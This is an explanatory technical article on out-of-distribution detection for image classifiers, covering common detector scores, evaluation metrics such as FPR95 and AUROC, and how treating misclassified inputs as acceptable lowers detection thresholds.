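# How misclassified inputs affect out-of-distribution detection, and what changes when they are rejected

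## How a detector accepts or rejects an input

An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed set of classes, even if the picture belongs to none of them. A classifier of pet breeds will label a photograph of a car as some breed, sometimes with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to identify such inputs before anyone acts on the classifier's output. The usual tool is a detector, a rule added to the classifier that gives every input a score and rejects the input if the score is too low. A system can then hand the rejected input to a person or fall back on a cautious default. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) describes this as especially important in self-driving cars and medical diagnosis.

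Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize beagles and two cat breeds that people easily confuse, Birmans and Ragdolls. It is given a clear photo of a beagle, which it labels correctly, a photo of a Ragdoll, which it labels "Birman", and a photo of a car. The two pets are in-distribution (ID) inputs, meaning that they come from the same distribution as the training pictures. The beagle is a correct ID input and the Ragdoll is a misclassified one. The car is OOD because its true class is not one of the three, so no prediction for it can be right. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same example to illustrate its formal definition, under which a distribution is OOD if it puts its probability where the training distribution has almost none. A pencil sketch of a beagle is called a covariate-shifted input, because it looks unlike the training photos but its true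 class is still one of the three.

### From logits to a decision

A neural classifier first turns the picture into a long list of numbers, its features, written here as a vector $h$. The last layer then computes one weighted sum of the features for each class $k$. These sums are the logits, $f_k$, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest. To read logits as probabilities one applies the softmax function, which for $C$ classes is

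$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j}}.$$

Suppose the beagle photo has logits of 9, 1 and 1 for beagle, Birman and Ragdoll. Softmax gives "beagle" a probability of 0.999. The cat photo has logits of 1, 7 and 6.8, so "Birman" gets 0.55 and "Ragdoll" 0.45. The car photo has logits of 4, 1 and 1. All three are low, but the first is 3 higher than the others, so "beagle" gets 0.91. Accuracy is the share of ID test pictures whose predicted class is the true one, so neither the size of the logits nor the car affects it.

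The detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input $x$ and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023), the detector accepts $x$ if $S(x) > \tau$ and rejects it if $S(x) \le \tau$. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) still describes this design as dominant. Many scores are "post hoc", meaning they need only the trained classifier and don't require retraining it, so its predictions and accuracy don't change.

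### Five scores

In the formulas below, a higher score always means more reason to accept the input, although some of the original papers define their score the opposite way, as a measure of how unusual the input is.

**Maximum softmax probability (MSP)** is the standard baseline, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, introduced:

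$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k.$$

The intuition is that a classifier tends to commit less firmly to one class when the input is strange or the answer is wrong.

**Maximum logit** skips the softmax:

$$S_{\text{logit}}(x) = \max_k f_k.$$

It measures the evidence for the best class, regardless of the evidence for the other classes. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it because large classifiers have many classes that look alike. Probability then spreads over several of them, and a familiar picture, such as the cat, gets a low MSP only because its exact class is hard to determine.

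**Energy** pools the evidence for all classes. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, borrow the term from physics, where low energy goes with likely states, and use the negative energy as the score. In its simplest form, with a scaling constant known as the temperature set to 1, it is

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{f_k}.$$

An input has a high energy score if at least one class has a large logit. A second large logit raises the energy score but lowers the MSP. The logarithm of the MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score, so adding 5 to every logit raises the energy score by 5 and leaves the MSP unchanged. The MSP can therefore hide differences in the size of the logits, as Liu and colleagues show with two real images, one from the classifier's training domain and one of a house number. Their MSPs were 1.0 and 0.99,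 while their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

**Virtual-logit matching (ViM)** goes back a step, to the features. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, start from the observation that the features of training pictures lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the full feature space. They find that subspace from the training data, split each new feature vector into the part inside and the part outside, and call the outside part the residual, $r$. The score is

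$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{f_k} - \alpha \lVert r \rVert.$$

This is the energy score with a penalty for features that break the pattern of the training data. The constant $\alpha$ puts the two terms on the same scale by making the average penalty over training pictures equal to their average maximum logit. In the original construction, the penalty is the logit of an invented "none of the above" class, and the detector uses that class's softmax probability as its score. Apart from the reversed sign, the formula here ranks inputs in the same order.

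**GradNorm** looks at gradients. A gradient records, for every weight in the network, how fast some quantity changes as that weight changes. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, take as their quantity the distance between the predicted probabilities and a perfectly even spread over all classes (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), and measure the total size of its gradient. No true label enters the calculation, so it works on inputs nobody has labelled. For the weights of the last layer, again at temperature 1, the result has a closed form:

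$$S_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{1}{C}\Big(\sum_i |h_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{C} |1 - C\,p_k|\Big).$$

The score is high when the features are large and the prediction is concentrated on few classes.

Only MSP uses the class probabilities alone. Maximum logit and energy use the logits, ViM uses the logits and the features, and GradNorm uses a gradient that reduces to features times probabilities. The last two rows of the table therefore also require assumed feature values. These are penalties of 7.5, 8 and 12 and total feature sizes of 30, 28 and 12 for the beagle, the cat and the car, respectively.

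| Score | Works from | Clear beagle | Ambiguous cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | probabilities | 0.999 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Maximum logit | logits | 9.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Energy | logits | 9.0 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| ViM | logits and features | 1.5 | −0.4 | −7.9 |
| GradNorm | gradients | 40 | 19 | 14 |

All five scores rank the beagle first. MSP ranks the car above the cat, so an MSP detector that rejects this car must also reject the cat. The other four scores reverse this order. The numbers are invented, so they don't show how often real scores disagree in this way.

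### Measuring a detector

A detector can reject an input it should accept or accept one it should reject, and moving the threshold makes one mistake rarer and the other more common. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of inputs it should accept that it does accept. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of a group it should reject, such as the OOD inputs, that it accepts.

Suppose the test set holds 20 pets and 10 cars, and the score is energy. The lowest-scoring pet has 4.2, the next has 5.0, and the other eighteen are above 6. Two cars score 5.5 and 4.6, and the other eight score 4.1 or below. If all the pets should be accepted, a threshold of 4.2 gives a TPR of 95%, because 19 of the 20 score above it. It also accepts two of the ten cars, an FPR of 20%. Raising the threshold to 5.5 rejects every car but lowers the TPR to 90%.

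The first of these results, FPR at 95% TPR (FPR95), is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of the inputs to be accepted pass. Lower is better. Setting the threshold this way requires only ID data, which is convenient because nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs will turn up. According to *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022), the usual test treats the classifier's whole validation set as ID, and therefore as inputs to accept, including images the classifier gets wrong. Averly and Chao instead set the threshold using only the ID inputs that the classifier gets right.

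The other common measure, the AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the area under the "receiver operating characteristic" curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen input from the group to be accepted scores higher than a randomly chosen one from the group to be rejected. The example has 200 pairs of a pet and a car. The car at 5.5 scores higher than two pets and the car at 4.6 scores higher than one, so the pet scores higher in 197 pairs and the AUROC is 98.5%. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

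"Positive" here means "accept", but papers differ on this. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a large collection of benchmarks, treats ID inputs as positive, while its successor by Zhang and colleagues treats OOD inputs as positive. The choice doesn't affect the AUROC, but it can change FPR95. Read literally, the reversed definition makes FPR95 the share of pets rejected at a threshold that rejects 95% of the cars. A paper that uses the reversed labels may not calculate FPR95 that way, however. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, labels OOD inputs positive but still measures FPR at the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID inputs.

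On these measures the newer scores have mostly beaten MSP. Liu and colleagues tested a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, against six OOD datasets. The average FPR95 was 51.0% with MSP and 33.0% with energy, but the average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, which shows that a large change at one threshold can go with a small change over all of them. For a classifier of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, Huang and colleagues reported an average FPR95 of 77.0% for MSP, 71.0% for energy and 54.7% for GradNorm. Wang and colleagues tested another ImageNet model and reported an average AUROC of 90.9% for ViM, against 86.6% for the best earlier score.

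A score's performance depends heavily on the classifier it is used with, though. *DAVIS* (Hassan et al., 2026) tested several of the same scores on ImageNet with different networks. GradNorm did better than MSP with MobileNet-v2 (an FPR95 of 44.8% against 71.3%) but worse with EfficientNet-b0 (90.6% against 67.1%). Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods and found that none was best on every dataset.

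### Two tasks with one score

Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced MSP both to predict whether a classifier had misclassified a test input from its own distribution and to detect inputs from a different distribution. They used the highest class probability for both tasks because it tended to be lower for wrong predictions and for OOD inputs than for correct predictions.

They did not claim that this number was a trustworthy probability. When given random noise, a classifier of handwritten digits assigned its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's wrong answers had an average probability of 80%. Correct answers tended to score even higher, and a detector needs only the ranking. For detecting errors, the AUROC was 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. For distinguishing each dataset's test images from photographs of scenes,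 it was 95% for CIFAR-10 and 91% for CIFAR-100.

The paper is not quite clear about which inputs the detector should accept in the second task. Its general description counts only correctly classified test examples as positive, but its account of the image experiments counts all test examples as positive.

Later work took up the tasks separately. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) addressed OOD images by rescaling the logits and slightly altering each input before computing the softmax. On CIFAR-10, with images from Tiny ImageNet as the OOD set, this reduced the FPR at 95% TPR from 34.7% to 4.3%. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) instead changed how the classifier was trained, and also measured how many OOD inputs the detector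 caught when 95% of ID inputs passed. By 2022, Yang and colleagues had gathered 35 methods from OOD detection and neighbouring fields in one codebase. The later version by Zhang and colleagues sorts its OOD datasets into "near" ones, which are hard to tell from the training data, and "far" ones, which are easier. For the pet classifier, a fox would probably be near and the car far. Zhang and colleagues note that a good system should also classify ID inputs accurately, but they treat that as a goal for any classifier and separating ID from OOD inputs as the specific concern of OOD detection.

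Detecting errors became a separate field, usually called failure prediction or misclassification detection. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) defines the task with the same kind of score and threshold, but only on ID inputs, where the detector should accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones. The misclassified Ragdoll should therefore be rejected in a failure-prediction benchmark but accepted in the usual OOD benchmark. The car appears only in the OOD benchmark.

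Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, report that each field now has its own benchmarks and algorithms and that most work still treats the two problems as independent. They also give a case where a different classifier does better on each field's test. They trained the same network on CIFAR-100 twice, once in the standard way and once with CutMix, which pastes patches of training images into one another. The CutMix version was better at separating CIFAR-100 images from handwritten digits, but its MSP was worse at identifying its errors.

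## Why accepting wrong predictions lowers the threshold

In the example with 20 pets and 10 cars, a threshold of 4.2 accepted 19 pets and two cars. A threshold of 5.5 rejected every car but accepted only 18 pets. If the two lowest-scoring pets, at 4.2 and 5.0, are cats that the classifier assigned to the wrong breed, the threshold of 5.5 accepts all 18 correct predictions and rejects both wrong ones along with the cars.

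Whether this is a good result depends on the acceptance criterion, the rule for which inputs a detector ought to accept. The usual test follows the all-ID criterion, under which the detector ought to accept every ID input. The threshold must then drop to 4.2, and the detector accepts the two cars along with the misclassified cat at 5.0. Under the correct-only criterion, the detector ought to accept only the ID inputs that the classifier labels correctly. The TPR at 5.5 is then 100%, so the threshold can stay there.

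Averly and Chao argue that the same thing happens with real classifiers. Their argument has three premises:

1. Misclassified ID inputs ("errors" for short) tend to score lower than correct ones.
2. The all-ID criterion requires the detector to accept most of these errors anyway, which pulls its threshold below the correct-only one.
3. Some OOD inputs score between the two thresholds, so the lower threshold lets them in.

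If all three hold, the detector accepts some OOD inputs in the usual test only because it also had to accept wrong predictions. The number of such inputs depends on the classifier's accuracy and the score.

### How many errors have to pass

The usual test counts every ID input as one the detector should accept, and *In or Out?* (2023) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) both follow this convention. The detector may still reject 5% of ID inputs, and in principle all of those could be misclassified. How much accepting misclassified inputs lowers the threshold therefore depends on how many there are.

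Let $A$ be the classifier's accuracy on ID inputs, $a_+$ the share of correct inputs that the detector accepts, and $a_-$ the share of errors that it accepts. The all-ID criterion sets the threshold so that

$$A\,a_+ + (1-A)\,a_- = 0.95.$$

Since $a_+$ cannot exceed 1, it follows that

$$a_- \ge \frac{0.95-A}{1-A}.$$

A standard ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image classifier, correctly classifies 76.1% of ImageNet's validation images. It gets 239 of every 1,000 images wrong, but the detector may reject only 50. Even a perfect detector of errors would therefore have to accept at least 189 of the 239 errors, or 79%. The minimum share of errors accepted is 83% for a classifier with 70% accuracy, 50% for one with 90%, and zero at 95% or above.

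This bound gives the least that the all-ID criterion can demand, but it doesn't tell us which threshold is lower. For that, start at the correct-only threshold, where $a_+ = 0.95$, and let $m$ be the share of errors that pass there. The share of all ID inputs that pass is

$$0.95A + (1-A)\,m = 0.95 - (1-A)(0.95-m).$$

If the correct-only threshold accepts less than 95% of errors ($m < 0.95$), it accepts less than 95% of all ID inputs, so the all-ID threshold must be lower. If $m > 0.95$, the all-ID threshold must be higher. The condition $m < 0.95$ is fairly weak. Most errors can score as high as correct predictions, as long as more than 5% of errors score at or below the correct-only threshold, which 5% of correct predictions also fail to clear.

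### Where errors fall under each score

Averly and Chao measured $m$ for five scores on the standard ResNet-50. Their results are in the first column of the table, and the other columns follow from the formula above.

| Score | Errors accepted at the correct-only threshold | All ID inputs accepted | Correct predictions rejected, per 1,000 ID images | Wrong predictions rejected, per 1,000 ID images |
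|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.7% | 87.0% | 38 | 92 |
| Maximum logit | 70.7% | 89.2% | 38 | 70 |
| Energy | 74.9% | 90.2% | 38 | 60 |
| ViM | 78.7% | 91.1% | 38 | 51 |
| GradNorm | 89.6% | 93.7% | 38 | 25 |

All five values are below 95%, so each detector needs a lower threshold under the all-ID criterion. The difference is largest for MSP, which accepts about 87% of ID inputs at the correct-only threshold. Of every 1,000 ID images, it rejects 130, of which 92 are wrong predictions and 38 are correct ones.

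Averly and Chao acknowledge that the higher threshold rejects more ID inputs but say that most of these are misclassified. If they mean all the ID inputs that the detector rejects, this is true for the first four scores but not for GradNorm, where only 25 of the 63 rejected images are misclassified.

They repeated the measurement on five other ImageNet classifiers, and MSP accepted the fewest errors on each, from 59.4% on a Vision Transformer to 72.1% on a version of ResNet-50 from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. GradNorm accepted the most errors on all six classifiers, at least 87.5% on each.

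Two other groups compared correct and misclassified inputs by AUROC. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) found that a correct ImageNet prediction scores higher than a wrong one 86.4% of the time with MSP, 77.7% with maximum logit and 76.2% with energy. The three methods rank in the same order in the table.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet in a different way. MSP averaged 84.8% on this measure. KNN, which scores an image by how close its features are to those of training images, averaged 63.2%. GRAM, which uses feature statistics from many layers of the network, averaged 50.0%, meaning that a misclassified image is as likely as not to outscore a correctly classified one.

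Whether misclassified inputs score low therefore depends on the score used. They tend to do so with scores computed from the classifier's output, less so with distances between features, and apparently not at all with GRAM. GRAM's AUROC of 50% gives no reason to expect a large gap between its two thresholds, but they could still differ, because AUROC averages over the whole range of scores and the thresholds depend only on the lowest few per cent.

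### Why MSP separates errors best

Averly and Chao's brief explanation is that training optimizes the classifier's probabilities to avoid misclassification. Training rewards a high probability for the true class, so when two classes are hard to tell apart, the classifier does best to divide the probability between them. If its probabilities were accurate, the highest one would equal the chance that the prediction is right, and no other score computed from those probabilities could rank errors better. Real classifiers are often overconfident, but overconfidence doesn't necessarily make the ranking worse.

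The logits show the difference from the other scores more concretely. Let $j$ be the predicted class, and measure how closely the other classes follow it by

$$R = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \ne j} e^{f_k - f_j}\Big).$$

$R$ is close to 0 if the predicted class is far ahead of all the others, and it is about 0.69 if one other class ties with it and the rest are far behind. The three simplest scores are then

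$$S_{\text{energy}} = f_j + R, \qquad S_{\text{logit}} = f_j, \qquad \log S_{\text{MSP}} = -R.$$

$R$ has opposite signs in energy and MSP, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) describes this as the main difference between them.

A classifier often makes a mistake because two classes look alike, as with the Ragdoll labelled "Birman", whose $R$ is 0.60, compared with only 0.09 for the car. The close second class lowers the cat's MSP score but adds 0.60 to its energy score. Energy and maximum logit still separate errors from correct predictions to some extent, because the largest logit tends to be lower when the prediction is wrong.

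Liu and colleagues regard the missing $f_j$ as a defect that makes MSP unsuitable for OOD detection, because familiar inputs tend to have larger logits. A score can still be good at identifying close calls between classes while being poor at detecting when all the logits are small. Which ability matters more for OOD inputs seems to depend on the network. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, the negative sign worked better on a variant of ResNet-50 and the positive sign worked better on MobileNetV3. On a Swin Transformer, using the largest logit alone worked best.

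ViM's penalty for unusual features does little to catch such errors. A Ragdoll that looks like those in the training set receives only a small penalty, even if the classifier predicts the wrong breed.

For GradNorm, the reason is one factor in its formula, $\sum_k |1 - C p_k|$, where $C$ is the number of classes. This sum equals $2(C-1)$ if one class has all the probability and $2(C-2)$ if two classes have half each. With the three pet classes, these values are 4 and 2, so an even split between two classes halves the score. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they are 1,998 and 1,996, so an even split between two breeds lowers GradNorm by only one part in a thousand, while it still halves the MSP. GradNorm therefore barely changes with the kind of uncertainty that accompanies many misclassifications, which is consistent with the 89.6% of errors it accepts.

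### OOD inputs between the two thresholds

A lower threshold does harm only if some OOD inputs score between it and the higher one. On the standard ResNet-50, Averly and Chao found that a smaller share of OOD inputs passed at the higher, correct-only threshold for all five scores, averaged over eight OOD datasets, so some OOD inputs did score between the two thresholds.

In some cases, the choice between the thresholds makes little difference. ImageNet-O, one of the eight datasets, consists of images chosen to fool a ResNet-50 that uses MSP, and all of them score above both MSP thresholds. ViM gives almost every picture of a house number a score below both of its thresholds.

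Between these extremes, the number of OOD inputs in the gap depends on how similar their scores are to those of errors. With MSP they are very similar. Yang and colleagues compared ImageNet's validation images with 31,807 pictures from 637 other classes, selected by hand to avoid overlap with ImageNet's classes. Correctly classified ImageNet images had a higher MSP than OOD pictures in 86.9% of pairs, but misclassified ones did in only 54.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A threshold low enough to accept most of the errors will therefore accept many of the OOD pictures too.

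Krumpl and colleagues found the same pattern with a wider range of OOD images, some of them much easier to recognize as unfamiliar. The AUROC for MSP was 90.7% when separating OOD inputs from correctly classified inputs, and 67.7% when separating them from misclassified ones. The gap averaged about 10 points across all their detectors, but it was smaller for KNN (89.1% and 84.0%), and GRAM scored 89.7% on both. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) also reports that every detector tested was much better at telling OOD inputs from correctly classified CIFAR-10 images than from misclassified ones.

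DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, had already made use of this resemblance. They wanted to set a threshold without any OOD examples, so they tried using misclassified inputs as stand-ins.

Their two scores were MSP and a confidence value between 0 and 1, which they trained the network to produce as an extra output. During training, they blended the true answer into the network's prediction, using more of it when confidence was lower, and added a penalty that grew as confidence fell. The blending helps most when the network's own answer would be wrong, so low confidence reduces the total loss mainly on those inputs.

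They then chose the threshold that best separated correct from misclassified CIFAR-10 images and applied it to a mixture of photographs from other datasets. They measured detection error, which is the average of the share of ID inputs rejected and the share of OOD inputs accepted. For comparison, they also chose thresholds using real OOD examples.

| Network | MSP, threshold from OOD inputs | MSP, threshold from errors | Learned confidence, threshold from OOD inputs | Learned confidence, threshold from errors |
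|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 11.6% | 11.8% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Wide ResNet | 12.4% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| VGG13 | 11.7% | 12.3% | 9.1% | 10.8% |

Choosing the threshold with misclassified inputs instead of OOD inputs made detection worse by 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points with MSP and by 0.9 to 1.8 points with the learned confidence. In all of DeVries and Taylor's tests, the threshold chosen this way was higher than the best one for OOD inputs, so the detector was more cautious than it needed to be. They therefore called misclassified inputs a "conservative proxy".

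This experiment supports the argument because, if the threshold that rejects errors also rejects most OOD inputs, a criterion that requires accepting errors will tend to accept OOD inputs too. However, the experiment covers only small images and two scores, both of which respond to uncertainty about the class. With GRAM, errors score higher than OOD inputs about as often as correct predictions do, so the scores of errors would be a poor guide to the scores of OOD inputs.

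### When the threshold hardly moves, or moves up

The difference between the criteria shrinks as the classifier improves and disappears at 100% accuracy. At the correct-only threshold, the share of ID inputs that pass falls short of 95% by $(1-A)(0.95-m)$, which is at most $0.95(1-A)$. DeVries and Taylor also trained classifiers of house-number digits that were about 97% accurate. At that accuracy, the shortfall is at most 2.9 percentage points, even if the detector rejects all misclassified inputs. If it accepted 61.7% of them, as MSP did on ImageNet, the shortfall would be 1 point, compared with 8 for the ResNet-50.

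The argument also fails if errors don't score low, and in one case the threshold clearly rises. Averly and Chao tested a second ResNet-50, which they call "robust", trained for longer and with additional techniques that raised its accuracy to 80.9%. At the correct-only threshold, GradNorm accepted 95% of this classifier's correct predictions and 99.2% of its errors, which together make up 95.8% of ID inputs. The all-ID threshold accepts only 95% of ID inputs, so it is higher.

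This detector would reject about 42 of every 1,000 ID images, even though the classifier would label about 40 of those correctly. Here the correct-only criterion lowers the threshold, so the detector accepts slightly more OOD inputs.

GradNorm also accepted 98.1% of the Vision Transformer's errors, so its threshold rises there too. These are the only two reversals among the 30 combinations of six classifiers and five scores. Energy comes close on the robust ResNet-50, where it accepted 94.4% of errors and its two thresholds are nearly the same. MSP accepted only 66.5% of that classifier's errors, so neither the classifier nor the score alone is enough to predict the direction. Averly and Chao suspect that some newer training techniques make classifiers more overconfident.

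### Does a higher threshold improve anything?

One could object that changing the criterion doesn't improve the detector. A detector has one ROC curve for telling correct predictions from OOD inputs, and the criterion only selects a point on it. Anyone who wanted fewer OOD inputs to pass could already accept 87% of ID inputs instead of 95%. A higher threshold also rejects more correct predictions.

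With a single score, accepting wrong predictions lowers the threshold, which lets in more OOD inputs. Averly and Chao write that a higher threshold can reject more OOD inputs without sacrificing the TPR for correct predictions. The TPR does stay at the usual target of 95%. But with MSP on the ResNet-50, the threshold set on all ID inputs accepts more than 95% of correct predictions, so raising it rejects some that were previously accepted.

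Going from the all-ID threshold to the correct-only threshold rejects about 80 more of every 1,000 ID images. The all-ID threshold accepts at least 189 errors and the correct-only threshold accepts 147, so at least 42 of those 80 images are errors and at most 38 are correct predictions.

A lower limit on the number of correct predictions lost requires one more assumption, that errors make up a growing share of ID images as the MSP falls. If so, a plot of the share of correct predictions accepted against the share of errors accepted lies on or above the straight line from the correct-only point (61.7% of errors, 95% of correct predictions) to the point where everything passes. On that line, 95% of all ID images pass when 85% of errors and 98% of correct predictions pass. The true all-ID threshold must therefore accept at least 98% of correct predictions, and raising it to the correct-only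 threshold rejects at least 23 more of them per 1,000 ID images. The user therefore loses between 23 and 38 correct predictions, while the detector rejects between 42 and 56 more wrong ones, as well as any OOD inputs that score between the two thresholds.

The objection is weaker when comparing different scores, as benchmarks do. Under the all-ID criterion, every detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, but the proportions of correct and wrong predictions among them vary. On the ResNet-50, GradNorm accepts at least 89.6% of errors at the all-ID threshold, because it accepts that many at the correct-only threshold, which is higher. By the formula, it then accepts at most 96.7% of correct predictions. GradNorm therefore rejects at least 25 correct predictions per 1,000 ID images, whereas MSP, by the estimate above, rejects at most 15.

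The usual test thus compares the two detectors at different rates of accepting correct predictions, which puts MSP at a disadvantage. Errors have low MSPs and fill most of the 5% of ID inputs that the detector may reject. Its threshold therefore has to stay low, and MSP accepts OOD inputs that score just above that threshold. With GradNorm, correct predictions make up more of the rejected 5%, so its threshold can sit higher relative to them. Under the correct-only criterion, both detectors accept 95% of correct predictions. The resulting FPR for OOD inputs leaves errors out, so rejecting them does not improve MSP's result.

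The same problem affects AUROC, where there is no threshold to move. As Yang and colleagues point out, the usual AUROC for ID against OOD inputs is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = A \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-A)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}.$$

The first term on the right compares OOD inputs with correct predictions, and the second compares them with wrong predictions. Ranking wrong predictions higher can therefore improve a score's result, and Yang and colleagues found that this happens with maximum logit and energy. The last column of the table applies their measurements to a classifier with the ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.1%.

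| Score | Correct predictions against OOD | Wrong predictions against OOD | All ID inputs against OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9% | 54.7% | 79.2% |
| Maximum logit | 86.3% | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Energy | 85.4% | 62.4% | 79.9% |

MSP ranks last when all ID inputs count and first when only correctly predicted ones do. The differences between methods on correctly predicted inputs are small, at most 1.5 points, but they don't depend on the choice of threshold.

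## Three ways to treat a misclassified input

Comparing OOD inputs with correct predictions alone leaves the classifier's errors out of the test. This is not the same as asking the detector to reject them. A test can treat a misclassified ID input in three ways:

1. Accept it, as the all-ID criterion of conventional OOD detection does. Rejecting the error then lowers the TPR.
2. Reject it. The detector ought to reject the error as well as OOD inputs, so accepting it counts as a false positive.
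3. Leave it out. The error belongs to neither group, and nothing the detector does with it affects the result.

The second and third treatments both use the correct-only threshold, so with the same score they accept the same OOD inputs. They differ only in whether accepting a misclassified input counts against the detector.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, leave misclassified inputs out when they test on new classes. They object to the usual test because it rewards a score for failing to detect errors. But if errors counted as inputs to reject, a score could do well by catching them, and the result would show less about how well it detects new classes. Their tests on ordinary ID data and covariate-shifted data count errors as failures, so they aren't suggesting that a deployed detector may accept them.

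### Four formulations that reject errors

Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, call their task unknown detection. For a classifier of lions and tigers, the unknowns are leopards, cars, and any lions and tigers that it misclassifies. "Unknown" describes a single picture rather than a class, so one picture of a lion can be known and another unknown. Their benchmark has no covariate-shifted images.

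*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) groups inputs in the same way but also assigns a cost to each mistake. Selective classification is the older practice of letting a classifier abstain and judging it by its errors on the inputs it accepts. Xia and Bouganis add OOD inputs and call the result SCOD. Accepting a correct prediction has a cost of 0, accepting an error has a cost of $\beta$, and accepting an OOD input has a cost of $1-\beta$, where the user chooses $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Their OOD inputs all come from classes the classifier doesn't have. Their costs therefore don't cover an input like a sketch of a beagle, which belongs to a class the classifier has but doesn't come from the training distribution.

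Covariate-shifted inputs are central to out-of-model-scope detection, which Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose. A classifier's scope is the set of inputs that it labels correctly,

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted class and $\Omega(x)$ the true one. An ideal detector accepts everything inside the scope and rejects everything outside it. Guérin and colleagues argue that "OOD" has no clear boundary for shifted inputs. One of their classifiers labels 93.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. As they brighten the images in three steps, its accuracy drops to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. It is hard to say at which step the images become OOD, but anyone with the labels can check whether each prediction is right.

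Averly and Chao use the same rule and call it model-specific OOD detection. The main difference is that they report results at the correct-only threshold separately for correct ID, misclassified ID, correct covariate-shifted, misclassified covariate-shifted and OOD inputs. They also point out that accepting every covariate-shifted input makes sense only if the classifier gets all of them right, and rejecting every one makes sense only if it gets all of them wrong. The standard ResNet-50 labels 24.1% of a set of ImageNet sketches correctly, so neither condition holds.

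| Formulation | Correct ID | Misclassified ID | Covariate-shifted, correct | Covariate-shifted, misclassified | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional OOD detection | accept | accept | usually not included | usually not included | reject |
| Jaeger and colleagues' new-class test | accept | leave out | not included | not included | reject |
| Unknown detection | accept | reject | not included | not included | reject |
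| SCOD | accept | reject | not included | not included | reject |
| Out-of-model-scope detection | accept | reject | accept | reject | reject |
| Model-specific OOD detection | accept | reject | accept | reject | reject |

The terminology is still changing. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the idea of model scope but reserves "OOD monitoring" for methods that look only at the input, for example at its brightness. MSP and energy use the classifier's output, so under this scheme they monitor model scope, and the fair way to judge them is against whether the classifier's predictions are correct.

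### Hard cases

Under the conventional test, the detector should accept the photo of a Ragdoll that the classifier labels "Birman". The new-class test leaves it out, and under the other four formulations the detector should reject it. If a second photo is just as ambiguous and gets the same score, but the classifier happens to guess right, those four formulations require the detector to accept the second photo and reject the first. No threshold can do this, so some of the errors they count against a detector are impossible to avoid with the score it has.

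A pencil sketch that the classifier correctly labels "beagle" is inside its scope, so out-of-model-scope and model-specific detection accept it. Conventional OOD detection has no agreed rule for such pictures. Most benchmarks contain none, and the few that include them either treat them all as ID or treat them all as OOD. Unknown detection and SCOD don't establish how to treat the sketch either, because their tests exclude covariate-shifted inputs.

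Whether a photo is OOD depends on how finely the classes are divided as well as on what it shows. A photo of a Siamese cat belongs to none of the classes beagle, Birman and Ragdoll, so all six formulations reject it. But if the classes were "dog" and "cat", and the training set contained no Siamese cats, the same photo would be an unfamiliar example of a known class. Jaeger and colleagues call this a sub-class shift and count it as a covariate shift. Out-of-model-scope and model-specific detection would then accept the photo if the classifier labelled it "cat".

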